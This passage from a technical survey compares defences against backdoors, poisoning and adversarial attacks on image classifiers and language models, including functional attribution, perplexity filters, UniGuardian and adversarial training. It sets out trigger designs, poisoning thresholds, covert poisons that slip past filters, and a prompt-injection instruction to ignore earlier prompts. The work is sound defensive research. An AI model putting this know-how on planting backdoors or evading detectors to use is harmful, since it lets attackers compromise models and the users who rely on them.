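Lyons Keenan and colleagues take this approach. Their weight-sampling test, described earlier, flags inputs whose losses correlate poorly with those of trusted examples. They call it functional attribution, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the trusted examples into two sets, one for choosing the weights and one for comparison.
2. Start at the trained weights and take many small random steps. At each step, also push the weights towards a lower loss on the first set and back towards their trained values.
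3. After each step, record the loss on every comparison example and every new input. Use the model's original prediction as the label, since a new input has no known one.
4. Average the correlations between the new input's losses and those of each comparison example.

Suppose a trusted image has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 under four sets of weights. A clean image with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it. A triggered image with losses of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0. The real tests on images used 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

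For images, averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average often helps, because a clean image should resemble at least one class. Another variant replaces correlation with concordance, which also falls when two sets of losses differ in size or spread. This can help because triggered inputs tend to have higher losses.

### Results on backdoors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used the defence effectiveness rating

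DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

where ΔASR is the fall in the attack's success rate and ΔACC is the fall in accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that lowers the success rate from 100% to 10% and costs four points of accuracy scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

The best single-input version also has this average rating at a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven other defences. The table gives the average over 25 combinations of trigger and dataset, along with some individual results. The batch version uses the correlations among all the test images to place them on a map, then measures how far each image is from its nearest trusted examples.

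| Trigger and dataset | STRIP | Average correlation | Concordance by class | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 25 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.928 | 0.972 |
| Slight warp, CIFAR-10 | 0.500 | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Slight warp, traffic signs | 0.500 | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Blended image, traffic signs | 0.503 | 0.996 | 0.860 | 0.997 |
| Reduced colour depth, Tiny ImageNet | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.765 | 0.998 |

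STRIP failed against the slight warp on traffic signs, as it had on CIFAR-10, while functional attribution worked well on both datasets. But the best single-input version varied, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to choose one in advance. Average correlation, for example, was nearly perfect for the blended image on traffic signs and useless for reduced colour depth on Tiny ImageNet.

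The ratings are also optimistic because the researchers set each run-time detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which requires knowing which inputs carry a trigger. The batch version had a further advantage because nearly half the test images in each comparison carried the same kind of trigger, probably a far larger share than in real traffic.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best single-input version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best of the other defences and 0.70 for the batch version. Part of this drop may come from weaker attacks. If an attack succeeds only 40% of the time, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.70, because the success rate can't fall by more than 40 points.

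Functional attribution had an AUROC above 0.98 in every test on backdoored language models. In the hardest case for the other detectors, the model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.98 on this case, and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.55. Functional attribution also scored 1.00 on a model trained to make triggered inputs look normal to a Mahalanobis detector, which scored 0.66. That model wasn't trained to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who prepared for it.

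Lyons Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on EleutherAI's arithmetic models. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because simpler detectors were already nearly perfect on arithmetic.

The detector needs clean trusted examples, but not many. With 50 trusted images, the version that averages correlations by class still had an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the attack, its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The main drawback is that the detector is slow. Checking an image took about 120 milliseconds, compared with 3 for STRIP, though using fewer steps could reduce this to about 15. Checking a text took 12 seconds on a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion.

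### Results on adversarial examples

The tests on adversarial examples used a clean CIFAR-10 classifier and kept the settings from the backdoor tests. AUROC was 0.98 and 0.97 for two strong iterative attacks, 0.88 for the one-step gradient attack and 0.89 for an attack that only queries the model. The score and its direction therefore transferred without adjustment. But these results come only from the batch version, so they don't show how well the method would detect a single adversarial example as it arrives. They also don't show whether one threshold would work for both backdoors and adversarial examples.

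In another experiment, Lyons Keenan and colleagues put clean images, triggered images, adversarial examples and photographs of house numbers through the same backdoored classifier. They then mapped the images so that those with highly correlated losses lay close together. Triggered and adversarial images both separated from clean ones but formed different clusters. This suggests that the method catches both attacks because each differs from normal processing, even though the two have little in common.

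The experiment can't establish this second point because the adversarial examples and the triggered images never shared a target class. The trigger sent every image to class 0. The researchers aimed each adversarial example at the class after its own and left out class 9, whose images would have gone to class 0, so that the perturbation wouldn't imitate the trigger. Since the map grouped images mainly by predicted class, the two kinds of images would probably have formed separate clusters even if the network had processed them in similar ways. A fairer test would aim both attacks at the same class.

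### Does the explanation cover behaviour that nobody planted?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the loss on trusted data. Changing the weights in some directions, called sharp, raises this loss quickly. In other directions, called flat, it hardly matters. The covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

Σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the two inputs' gradients along direction i, λᵢ is the curvature in that direction, and β and γ are settings of the sampling. Flat directions have low curvature and so count more. Dividing by the standard deviations of the losses turns the covariance into a correlation.

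Suppose a sharp direction has a weight of 0.1 and a flat direction has a weight of 1, and a trusted example's gradient lies entirely in the sharp direction. An input with a gradient of 1 in the sharp direction and 0.1 in the flat one has a correlation of 0.95 with the trusted example. The correlation is only 0.16 for an input with a gradient of 0.5 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one.

A backdoor should resemble the second case, because an attacker who changed the weights in sharp directions would damage accuracy on clean inputs. The researchers checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate the curvature exactly. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. The researchers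 caution that larger models may behave differently and that the derivation assumes a regular curvature that real networks lack.

This argument doesn't cover an adversarial example on a clean network, because nobody changed the weights or had to preserve accuracy. If the perturbation only activates features the network uses for clean images, the example's gradients should lie largely in sharp directions and its losses should correlate with those of trusted examples. The method still detected adversarial examples on a clean network, so detection doesn't require a planted behaviour.

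Flat directions may also matter in a model where nobody has hidden anything. Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix W, and clean inputs never produce activations along some direction u. Changing the weights that act on u then has no effect on clean inputs, so these weight directions are flat. The gradient for W is the product of an error signal and a, so any input with activations along u also has a gradient in those flat directions. Ma and colleagues and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues expect adversarial perturbations to move inputs in directions where clean data hardly vary, which would give the perturbed inputs such gradients.

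If this inference is right, functional attribution and Mahalanobis distance partly respond to the same property of adversarial examples. Both might therefore fail on a classifier trained to resist attacks, since EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector did no better than chance on one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested only a standard classifier, and measured gradients for clean and triggered images but not adversarial ones. Repeating the measurement on their small network would show whether the gradients of adversarial examples also lie in flat directions.

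## Screening prompts and training text for language models

Words can't be changed by amounts too small to see, as pixels can, so attacks on language models add or rewrite words. To plant a backdoor, the attacker inserts a trigger into some training examples, such as the meaningless word "cf" or the sentence "I watched 3D movies", and replaces the responses with the output they want. To attack a model without touching its training, the attacker adds a string to the prompt, often a garbled suffix found by a search algorithm, though ordinary words can also work. Prompt injection, a related attack, adds a plain instruction, such as one to ignore all earlier prompts. In all these attacks, a few words in the prompt steer the output, so a detector can look for words that seem out of place or words that the output depends on.

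### Improbable text

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability of token wᵢ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, perplexity is 50. If one token out of 20 has a probability of one in a million instead, perplexity rises to 82. With one such token out of 200, it only rises to about 52.5.

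ONION, a defence against backdoors from 2021, deletes each word in turn and measures perplexity again. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) gives the score of word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ its perplexity without word i. In the 20-token example, deleting the improbable token gives a score of about 32. ONION removes words that score above a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the model.

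Repeating the trigger can defeat ONION. In *BadPre* (2021), ONION reliably found single trigger words, and accuracy returned to normal. When the attackers put two trigger words side by side, most of the altered sentences got through because ONION usually removed only one of the two.

Perplexity can also expose garbled adversarial suffixes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested one filter on the whole prompt and another on short windows of it, where ordinary text can't dilute a garbled stretch. When the attacker also optimised for low perplexity, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Putting more weight on low perplexity made the attack ineffective.

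Later attacks largely avoided this trade-off. The suffixes in *AutoDAN* (2023) had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal prompts was 126. A filter would have had to flag over 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. Flagging low perplexity instead would catch these suffixes but miss garbled ones. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

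Even an attack that raises perplexity may not stand out. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varies so much among clean prompts that any single threshold would cause many errors. One attack raised average perplexity for only nine of 21 prompts.

Fluent backdoor triggers are similarly hard for ONION to remove. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is an emotional style of writing, so there is no odd word to delete. On news articles, the attack still worked at least 98% of the time after ONION had cleaned the text, compared with 26–50% for a different backdoor attack.

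*LinkPrompt* (2024) is a rare paper that applies a poison detector to adversarial attacks. It tests a filter modelled on ONION against adversarial strings that work on many inputs. The filter was mostly less effective against LinkPrompt's natural-sounding strings than against those of an earlier attack. Against the weaker LinkPrompt strings, it raised the attack's success rate, and the model's accuracy fell heavily.

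### Masking a few words at a time

Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, look for words that the output depends on, whether or not they are improbable. Their detector needs no training and treats backdoor triggers, adversarial strings and injected instructions alike:

1. The model answers the prompt as usual, producing k tokens.
2. The detector makes n copies of the prompt and replaces m randomly chosen words in each with a mask token.
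3. For each copy, the model processes the masked prompt followed by the original answer. The detector records the logits, which are the model's raw scores for every possible next token.
4. The detector measures how far the logits L_i for copy i have moved from the logits L_b for the unmasked prompt:

S_i = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(L_i,j) − σ(L_b,j))²

5. It standardises these shifts by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The largest result is the suspicion score.

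Here j indexes the tokens of the answer, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps each logit to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose ten masked copies give nine shifts of 0.01 and one of 0.20. The mean is 0.029. The variance is (9 × 0.019² + 0.171²)/10, or 0.003249, so the standard deviation is 0.057. The largest standardised shift is 0.171/0.057 = 3.

If the last shift is 0.02 instead of 0.20, the mean is 0.011, the standard deviation is 0.003 and the score is again 3. When nine of the ten shifts are equal, the tenth scores 3 however much larger it is. The score therefore measures how far one mask stands out from the others, so a harmless prompt in which every mask has a tiny effect can score as high as an attacked one. When the other shifts vary, a larger outlier scores higher, but the score cannot exceed √(n − 1) with n copies, which is 3 for ten copies.

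By default, the number of copies, n, is twice the prompt's length in words, and the number of words masked in each copy, m, is that length raised to the power 0.3. A prompt of 118 words gets 236 copies with about four masked words in each, so about eight copies mask any given word. If r copies share one large shift and the others share a small one, the score is √((n − r)/r), which is 5.3 for this prompt when r is 8. For a prompt of 1,235 words, the score is about 12. A threshold that suits short prompts may therefore flag too many long ones.

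Lin and colleagues report scores above 4,000 for some triggered prompts. Reaching such a score with the formula would require over 16 million masked copies, so their code presumably standardises the shifts differently. The limits calculated here apply to the method as the paper describes it.

### What the proposition assumes

The theory behind UniGuardian compares two masks of equal size on an attacked prompt. One mask, S_t, covers at least one word of the trigger, and the other, S_x, covers none. The proposition states that the loss on the attacker's target output is higher under the first mask by at least some margin γ > 0:

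loss(S_t) ≥ loss(S_x) + γ

This holds if

⟨∇F, Δ_t − Δ_x⟩ ≥ γ + (H/2)(‖Δ_t‖² + ‖Δ_x‖²)

where F is the loss as a function of the logits, ∇F is its gradient for the unmasked prompt, and Δ_t and Δ_x are the changes in the logits that the two masks cause. H limits how quickly the gradient can change along the way. The loss used here always has such a limit, so everything depends on the inequality.

The condition requires that masking the trigger push the logits further towards a higher loss than masking other words does, by a margin large enough to cover the curvature of the loss. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack doesn't guarantee the condition. It can even fail when the trigger has a very large effect, because the right-hand side grows with the square of the logit shifts. The loss would then probably still be higher with the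 trigger masked, but the proposition wouldn't prove it.

The proposition also concerns the loss on the attacker's target, while the detector measures squared shifts along the model's own answer. The first version of *UniGuardian* (2025) claimed to demonstrate the difference between attacked and clean prompts "both theoretically and empirically". The revised paper calls the theory a conditional analysis and relies on experiments to support the score itself.

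### Results on three attacks

Lin and colleagues used models with about 3, 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters. For prompt injection, they used two existing collections of attacks and three other datasets in which they gave half the prompts an added instruction to print a letter of apology. For the backdoors, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples, 5% of which contained a trigger and a fixed apology. For the adversarial attack, they added tags such as "#Disappointed" to texts so that the model misjudged their mood.

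The table gives the range of AUROCs across datasets and models. The ONION column uses the highest word score in each prompt. RAP adds a word that should make the model's output less probable for clean text but not for triggered text. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the prompt and checks whether the answers agree. The last column comes from asking a language model whether it would allow the prompt.

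| Attack | Models | UniGuardian | ONION | RAP | SmoothLLM | Asking a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3B–70B | 0.75–0.90 | 0.19–0.33 | 0.42–0.61 | 0.49–0.86 | 0.58–0.87 |
| Backdoor, "cf" | 8B | 0.94–1.00 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.52–0.92 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Backdoor, "I watched 3D movies" | 8B | 0.96–1.00 | 0.29–0.41 | 0.50–0.82 | 0.65–0.99 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Adversarial mood tags | 32B, 70B | 0.75–0.81 | 0.53–0.63 | Out of memory | 0.50 | 0.56–0.68 |

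UniGuardian had the highest AUROC in every backdoor and adversarial test. The paper says this is also true for prompt injection, but another method had a higher AUROC in three of those 20 tests.

ONION tended to rate clean prompts as more suspicious than prompts with injected instructions or the fluent trigger. This is probably because a fluent addition lengthens the prompt, so deleting any one word changes perplexity less than it would in the clean prompt. ONION did much better on maths problems with an injected rule to refuse any question containing "cf". Its AUROC there was 0.93 with the 8B model and 0.83 with the 70B model, compared with 0.93 and 0.96 for UniGuardian.

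UniGuardian detected backdoors more easily than mood tags, but the two tests used different models because the tags did not work well on small ones. The outputs also differed. Masking a backdoor trigger can turn a long, fixed apology into an ordinary answer, which shifts the logits at nearly every token.

All these results exclude attacks that failed to change the output as intended. The adversarial test covers only the tags, not the garbled suffixes that perplexity filters catch well. Lin and colleagues also tested malicious requests that another model had reworded to seem harmless. On these, UniGuardian's AUROC fell to 0.67, while asking a language model scored 0.81 and ONION's score did no better than guessing.

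The same quantity and direction therefore work for both backdoors and mood tags, but the best threshold varies. Accuracy was highest at thresholds of 4.0 and 4.3 on one set of prompt attacks, and at 7.0 and 6.0 on mood tags. Lin and colleagues suggest instead setting the threshold to flag a chosen share of harmless prompts.

The detector is also slow, even though it can score the copies while the model writes its answer. Checking an injection prompt took 7 seconds on the 32B model and 15 on the 70B model. The detector needs the model's logits, so in practice only the model's provider can run it.

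### Why both attacks look fragile here

Other tests for text flag a backdoor when the model's output stays steady despite changes to the text. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that the word RAP adds hardly changes the output on triggered text, and *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a version of STRIP for sentences based on the same idea. These tests disturb the text around the trigger and usually leave the trigger intact. UniGuardian instead looks for a sharp change in output, which occurs when it masks the trigger itself. Although these signals are opposite, RAP had an AUROC of 0.92 and UniGuardian 0.999 on the same film reviews and the same model with the "cf" backdoor.

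This works only if some mask disables the attack. If either of two trigger words is enough to activate a backdoor, a copy has to mask both. With the default settings and a 40-word prompt, the chance that at least one copy masks both is only about one in four.

Lin and colleagues tested a backdoor of this kind, with the triggers "cf" and "bb", and reported AUROCs of 0.98 or higher. A third of the triggered prompts contained both words. Some of these had no copy in which both words were masked, and if they had scored like clean prompts, the AUROC would have been about 0.88. So masking one trigger probably shifts the logits noticeably even when the other keeps the backdoor active. The test doesn't show what happens with many redundant triggers, or with a style that runs through the whole prompt. Lin and colleagues consider style triggers outside the method's scope.

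Clean prompts can also depend on a single word. In the question "Is 97 a prime number?", masking "97" removes what the answer depends on, so that mask would stand out just as a masked trigger would. The clean questions in the maths test contained such numbers, and UniGuardian still separated most of those questions from attacked ones. But the injected rule in that test replaced the whole solution with a refusal, and an attack with a subtler effect would be harder to distinguish from an important number.

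### How few poisoned documents are enough

Attacks make up a much smaller share of training text than they did of the prompts in these tests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens. Every model trained with 250 such documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

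The number of poisons also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A filter that removed over 60% of 250 poisons would leave fewer than 100, which might stop this attack, but the attacker could plant more. They left filtering to future work and didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows.

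Some attacks depend on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned rather than on a fixed number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers. They then removed every answer that referred to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases.

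### Filters for web text

The filters that developers apply to web pages remove most poisoned pages, mainly because they remove most pages of any kind. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages. Only 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 72% of the comments there survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates give a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisons. When the pages had their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters, only slightly more than the 5.5% of poisoned pages.

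Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims written in normal language.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned examples through four public filtering pipelines. The poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean counterparts. Film reviews with a rare trigger word passed the text pipelines exactly as often as clean reviews. Adding a perplexity filter, which these pipelines lack, removed only 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones.

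Zhang and colleagues also examined Poison Fountain, a service that feeds web crawlers deliberately faulty text and code. Its text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for real web text, so a perplexity filter would rank it as more natural. The filters passed 93.6% of its code and 95.0% of real code, although the researchers found errors in about two thirds of the Poison Fountain files they checked by hand. They did not train a model on this material, so its effect on models is unknown.

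Perplexity might work better on the documents of Souly and colleagues, because they contain a long run of random tokens, which is extremely improbable. The same researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Both halves of such a document can be fluent, so a filter could detect it only by the trigger and the change of language.

### Filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for slower checks. Draganov and colleagues first tested their filters on a known attack with the trigger "BadMagick". Comparing word frequencies with a clean dataset and using a language model as a judge each caught every poison. No filter caught more than 6% of the covert pro-target answers, about the rate at which these filters flag clean data. This was true even when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked. GPT-4.1 trained on the pro-UK data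 named the UK as its favourite in 56% of answers after the judge had filtered the data, compared with 50% after random filtering.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed to stop the attack, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare the poisons with. The features also came from a separate sentence model that had not trained on the poisons, and both methods work best on features from a model that has.

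Other covert poisons were similarly hard to detect. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) hides its poison in written-out reasoning. A perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poisons also flagged 18% of clean examples, which is worse than choosing at random. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge. Most versions found no poisons, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378.

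*GradSentry* (2026) reports better results with a signal from training. For each example, it calculates the gradient with respect to the model's weights and measures how evenly that gradient spreads over directions. Gradients from poisoned examples spread more evenly than those from clean ones. The method worked across several attacks and poisoning rates, but the tests covered only fine-tuning. The method also sets its threshold using the scores of the whole dataset, which a defender checking a single prompt doesn't have.

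Of the run-time signals, a language-model judge has worked most clearly on training text. Besides the "BadMagick" examples, it caught every poison from four less obvious attacks, although Draganov and colleagues had described each of those attacks to it. Perplexity has helped very little. Functional attribution did well on triggered prompts, but neither it nor UniGuardian was tested on training text in the work covered here.

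However, masking could be adapted to training text. *WeDef* (2022) describes an earlier method, BFClass, that removes suspicious words from training examples and checks whether the poisoned model's prediction changes. A curator could train a model on the suspect data, mask words in each training prompt, and measure the shift along the prompt's listed response. This might expose a trigger such as "cf", but probably not the answers of Draganov and colleagues, whose effect doesn't seem to depend on any particular word.

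## Robust training, and what theory says about detection

Instead of detecting attacks, a defender can train the model to withstand them. The standard method against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which solves

min over θ of Σ max over x′ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) of ℓ(f_θ(x′ᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss and B(xᵢ) contains every permitted alteration of image xᵢ, such as changing each pixel by up to 8/255. At each step, the defender searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the altered image with its listed label. If a model's prediction stays the same under such alterations, a trigger might also fail to change it. If that were always the case, the two attacks would probably exploit the same weakness, and detectors for them would be more likely to share a signal.

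### A trade-off on three datasets

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained networks on poisoned data with and without adversarial training. Their trigger was a sticker in the bottom-right corner, 3 by 3 pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 21 by 21 for ImageNet. They added it to 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, and left the labels unchanged.

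| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

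Adversarial training made the backdoor more effective on all three datasets and let the attacker use fewer poisoned examples. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the sticker worked 89% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 15% after ordinary training.

Weng and colleagues' explanation is that an adversarially trained network relies less on faint patterns, which a small perturbation can reverse, and more on plainly visible features, such as a sticker that always comes with the same label. But they don't regard a trigger that removes the blue from a small region as a robust feature, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 still rose from 34% to 72%.

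The sticker poisons were also hard to filter out. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, poisons made up 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images that spectral signatures removed at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. All the poisons came from one of ten equally sized classes, so they made up 50%, 10% and 5% of that class. Spectral signatures therefore did no better than removing images from the class at random, and neither did activation clustering. Both filters mostly did better on ordinary networks, but Weng and colleagues tested those with mislabelled poisons, which are easier to find, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from adversarial training.

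Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and retrains the model to ignore it, also seemed to work better with adversarial training. After this defence, an attack using a complex watermark on ImageNet still succeeded 39.8% of the time on the ordinary network and 4.0% of the time on the adversarially trained one, although the two networks again had different kinds of poison.

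### The kind and size of the perturbation

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, call this finding incomplete because it depends on which alterations the defender trains on. They varied the size of the pixel changes and tried spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their values. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results.

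| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Checkerboard patch | Pixel changes up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Checkerboard patch | Pixel changes up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Checkerboard patch | Moved pixels | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended cartoon cat | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended cartoon cat | Pixel changes up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

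Larger pixel changes, up to 12/255, made the patch more effective, as Weng and colleagues had found. Moving pixels stopped the patch with a smaller loss of accuracy, probably because it distorts the patch, but it did not work well against the blended cat. The search for the worst alteration also mattered, since random movements that reduced accuracy by about as much left the patch with a 45% success rate.

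A defender doesn't know which trigger an attacker used, so Gao, Wu and colleagues combined moved pixels with small changes to pixel values in training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 76% to about 56%, which few users would accept.

Even a faint trigger can survive adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training did not lower the success of a backdoor whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation.

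### Training on simulated poisons

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) changed what the defender practises against. Their method simulates a poisoning attack inside every training batch:

1. Split the batch at random into a poison part and a target part.
2. Alter the poison part so that training on it would make the model misclassify the target part. For backdoors, add a random patch to both parts instead.
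3. Train on both parts with their original labels.

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case where the simulated attacker only raises the loss on each image. The table gives success rates against attackers who, where possible, prepared for the defence.

| Attack | Victim's training | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor patches | From scratch | 87% | 13% |
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% |
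| Feature collision | Last layer | 100% | 15% |
| Convex polytope | Last layer | 90% | 40% |

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials per attack, so a success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Against gradient matching, their method reduced accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training did. It also protected far better than spectral signatures, activation clustering or Deep k-NN, even though the researchers gave those filters the exact number of poisons.

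### Adversarial examples that lead to the backdoor

In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) made adversarial examples against a trained model that already had a backdoor, without aiming at any particular class. In one CIFAR-10 test, the model assigned over 40% of them to the backdoor's target class, whereas examples made on a clean model were spread almost evenly over the classes. The examples made on the backdoored model were also close to triggered images in feature space. With the slight warp as the trigger, the average distance between the two was 0.90, compared with 2.64 between adversarial examples made on the backdoored model and those made on a clean one. Some of this closeness may only reflect the shared predicted class.

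They also prove a version of this for a linear classifier. If r is the adversarial perturbation and r_P its component along the trigger, then under their assumptions |r_P|/|r| exceeds a bound that grows with the number of poisons and the size of the trigger. They conclude that the two patterns are very similar, but the bound never rises above

(√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1) ≈ 0.38

A cosine similarity of 0.38 is far higher than chance would produce in an image with thousands of pixel values, but it still means the perturbation and the trigger are 67 degrees apart.

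The overlap isn't universal either. In most of the backdoored vision transformers described earlier, few adversarial examples reached the target class.

Where the overlap exists, a defender can use it to erase the backdoor. Niu and colleagues make adversarial examples from a small set of correctly labelled images, fine-tune the model on them with the correct labels, and then fine-tune it on the unaltered images to restore accuracy. With 5% of CIFAR-10 as clean data, the success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to 1.1% and that of the warp attack from 99.5% to 0.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data lowered the rates to 6.5% and 12.8%, so fine-tuning alone accounts for much of the reduction.

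The repaired model also helps to find poisons, because it should agree with the original model on a clean image but often disagree on a poisoned one. Ranking images by this disagreement identified 455 of 500 patched images. Combining the ranking with SPECTRE, a filter that looks for outliers in feature space, identified 499.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes another method, SAU, which looks for perturbations that mislead two versions of the model in the same way. Triggers tend to do this more than ordinary adversarial examples do, so the defender doesn't have to treat every adversarial example as a likely trigger.

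### Why hardening helps in one case and harms in another

Most of these results are compatible because the studies trained on different alterations and began with different labels. Suppose a faint natural pattern changes pixels by 5/255 and a sticker changes them by 200/255. Training against changes of up to 8/255 makes the natural pattern useless, since an attacker can reverse it, but the sticker keeps at least 192/255 of its contrast. If the sticker always appears with the target label, training encourages the network to rely on it more. Moving pixels makes the sticker less reliable as a trigger because it can break up the sticker's shape, and small pixel changes make a faint blended image less reliable because they can hide it.

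Geiping and colleagues make the trigger unreliable in another way, by training the network on images that carry many patches but keep their true labels. Niu and colleagues do something similar after training, when an adversarial attack can find the backdoor already in the network. If they had instead run adversarial training from scratch on the poisoned data, the poisoned examples would have kept the attacker's labels.

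This account doesn't explain why the checkerboard failed at 16/255, since changes of that size can't hide a high-contrast patch either. A network that loses 25 points of accuracy may have stopped learning many kinds of detail.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies a relative of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the training loss:

(κ/2) · average of ‖∇ₓL‖²

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how quickly the loss changes as the input changes, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a larger κ made the backdoor less successful but always lowered accuracy. The supporting theory covers mislabelled poisons that lie close together, so it doesn't contradict Weng and colleagues' result for correctly labelled stickers.

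For someone choosing a detector, these experiments show that resistance to one attack is poor evidence of resistance to the other.

### Filtering data and learning a robust classifier

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor attack is possible. If a feature is always zero in clean images, a linear classifier can put any weight on it without changing its predictions on those images, so an attacker can use the feature as a trigger. They call this room for extra associations memorization capacity and prove that, in their setting, a backdoor attack can succeed only if this capacity is above zero.

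Their results on detection concern two classes and rest on strong assumptions. The defender knows the set of patches the attacker may use, no patch changes an image's true class, and the attacker mislabels every poison. Some classifier of the permitted kind labels all clean data correctly. The defender can also minimise the robust loss, which is

L(h, S) = share of examples (x, y) in S for which some allowed patch makes h(patch(x)) ≠ y

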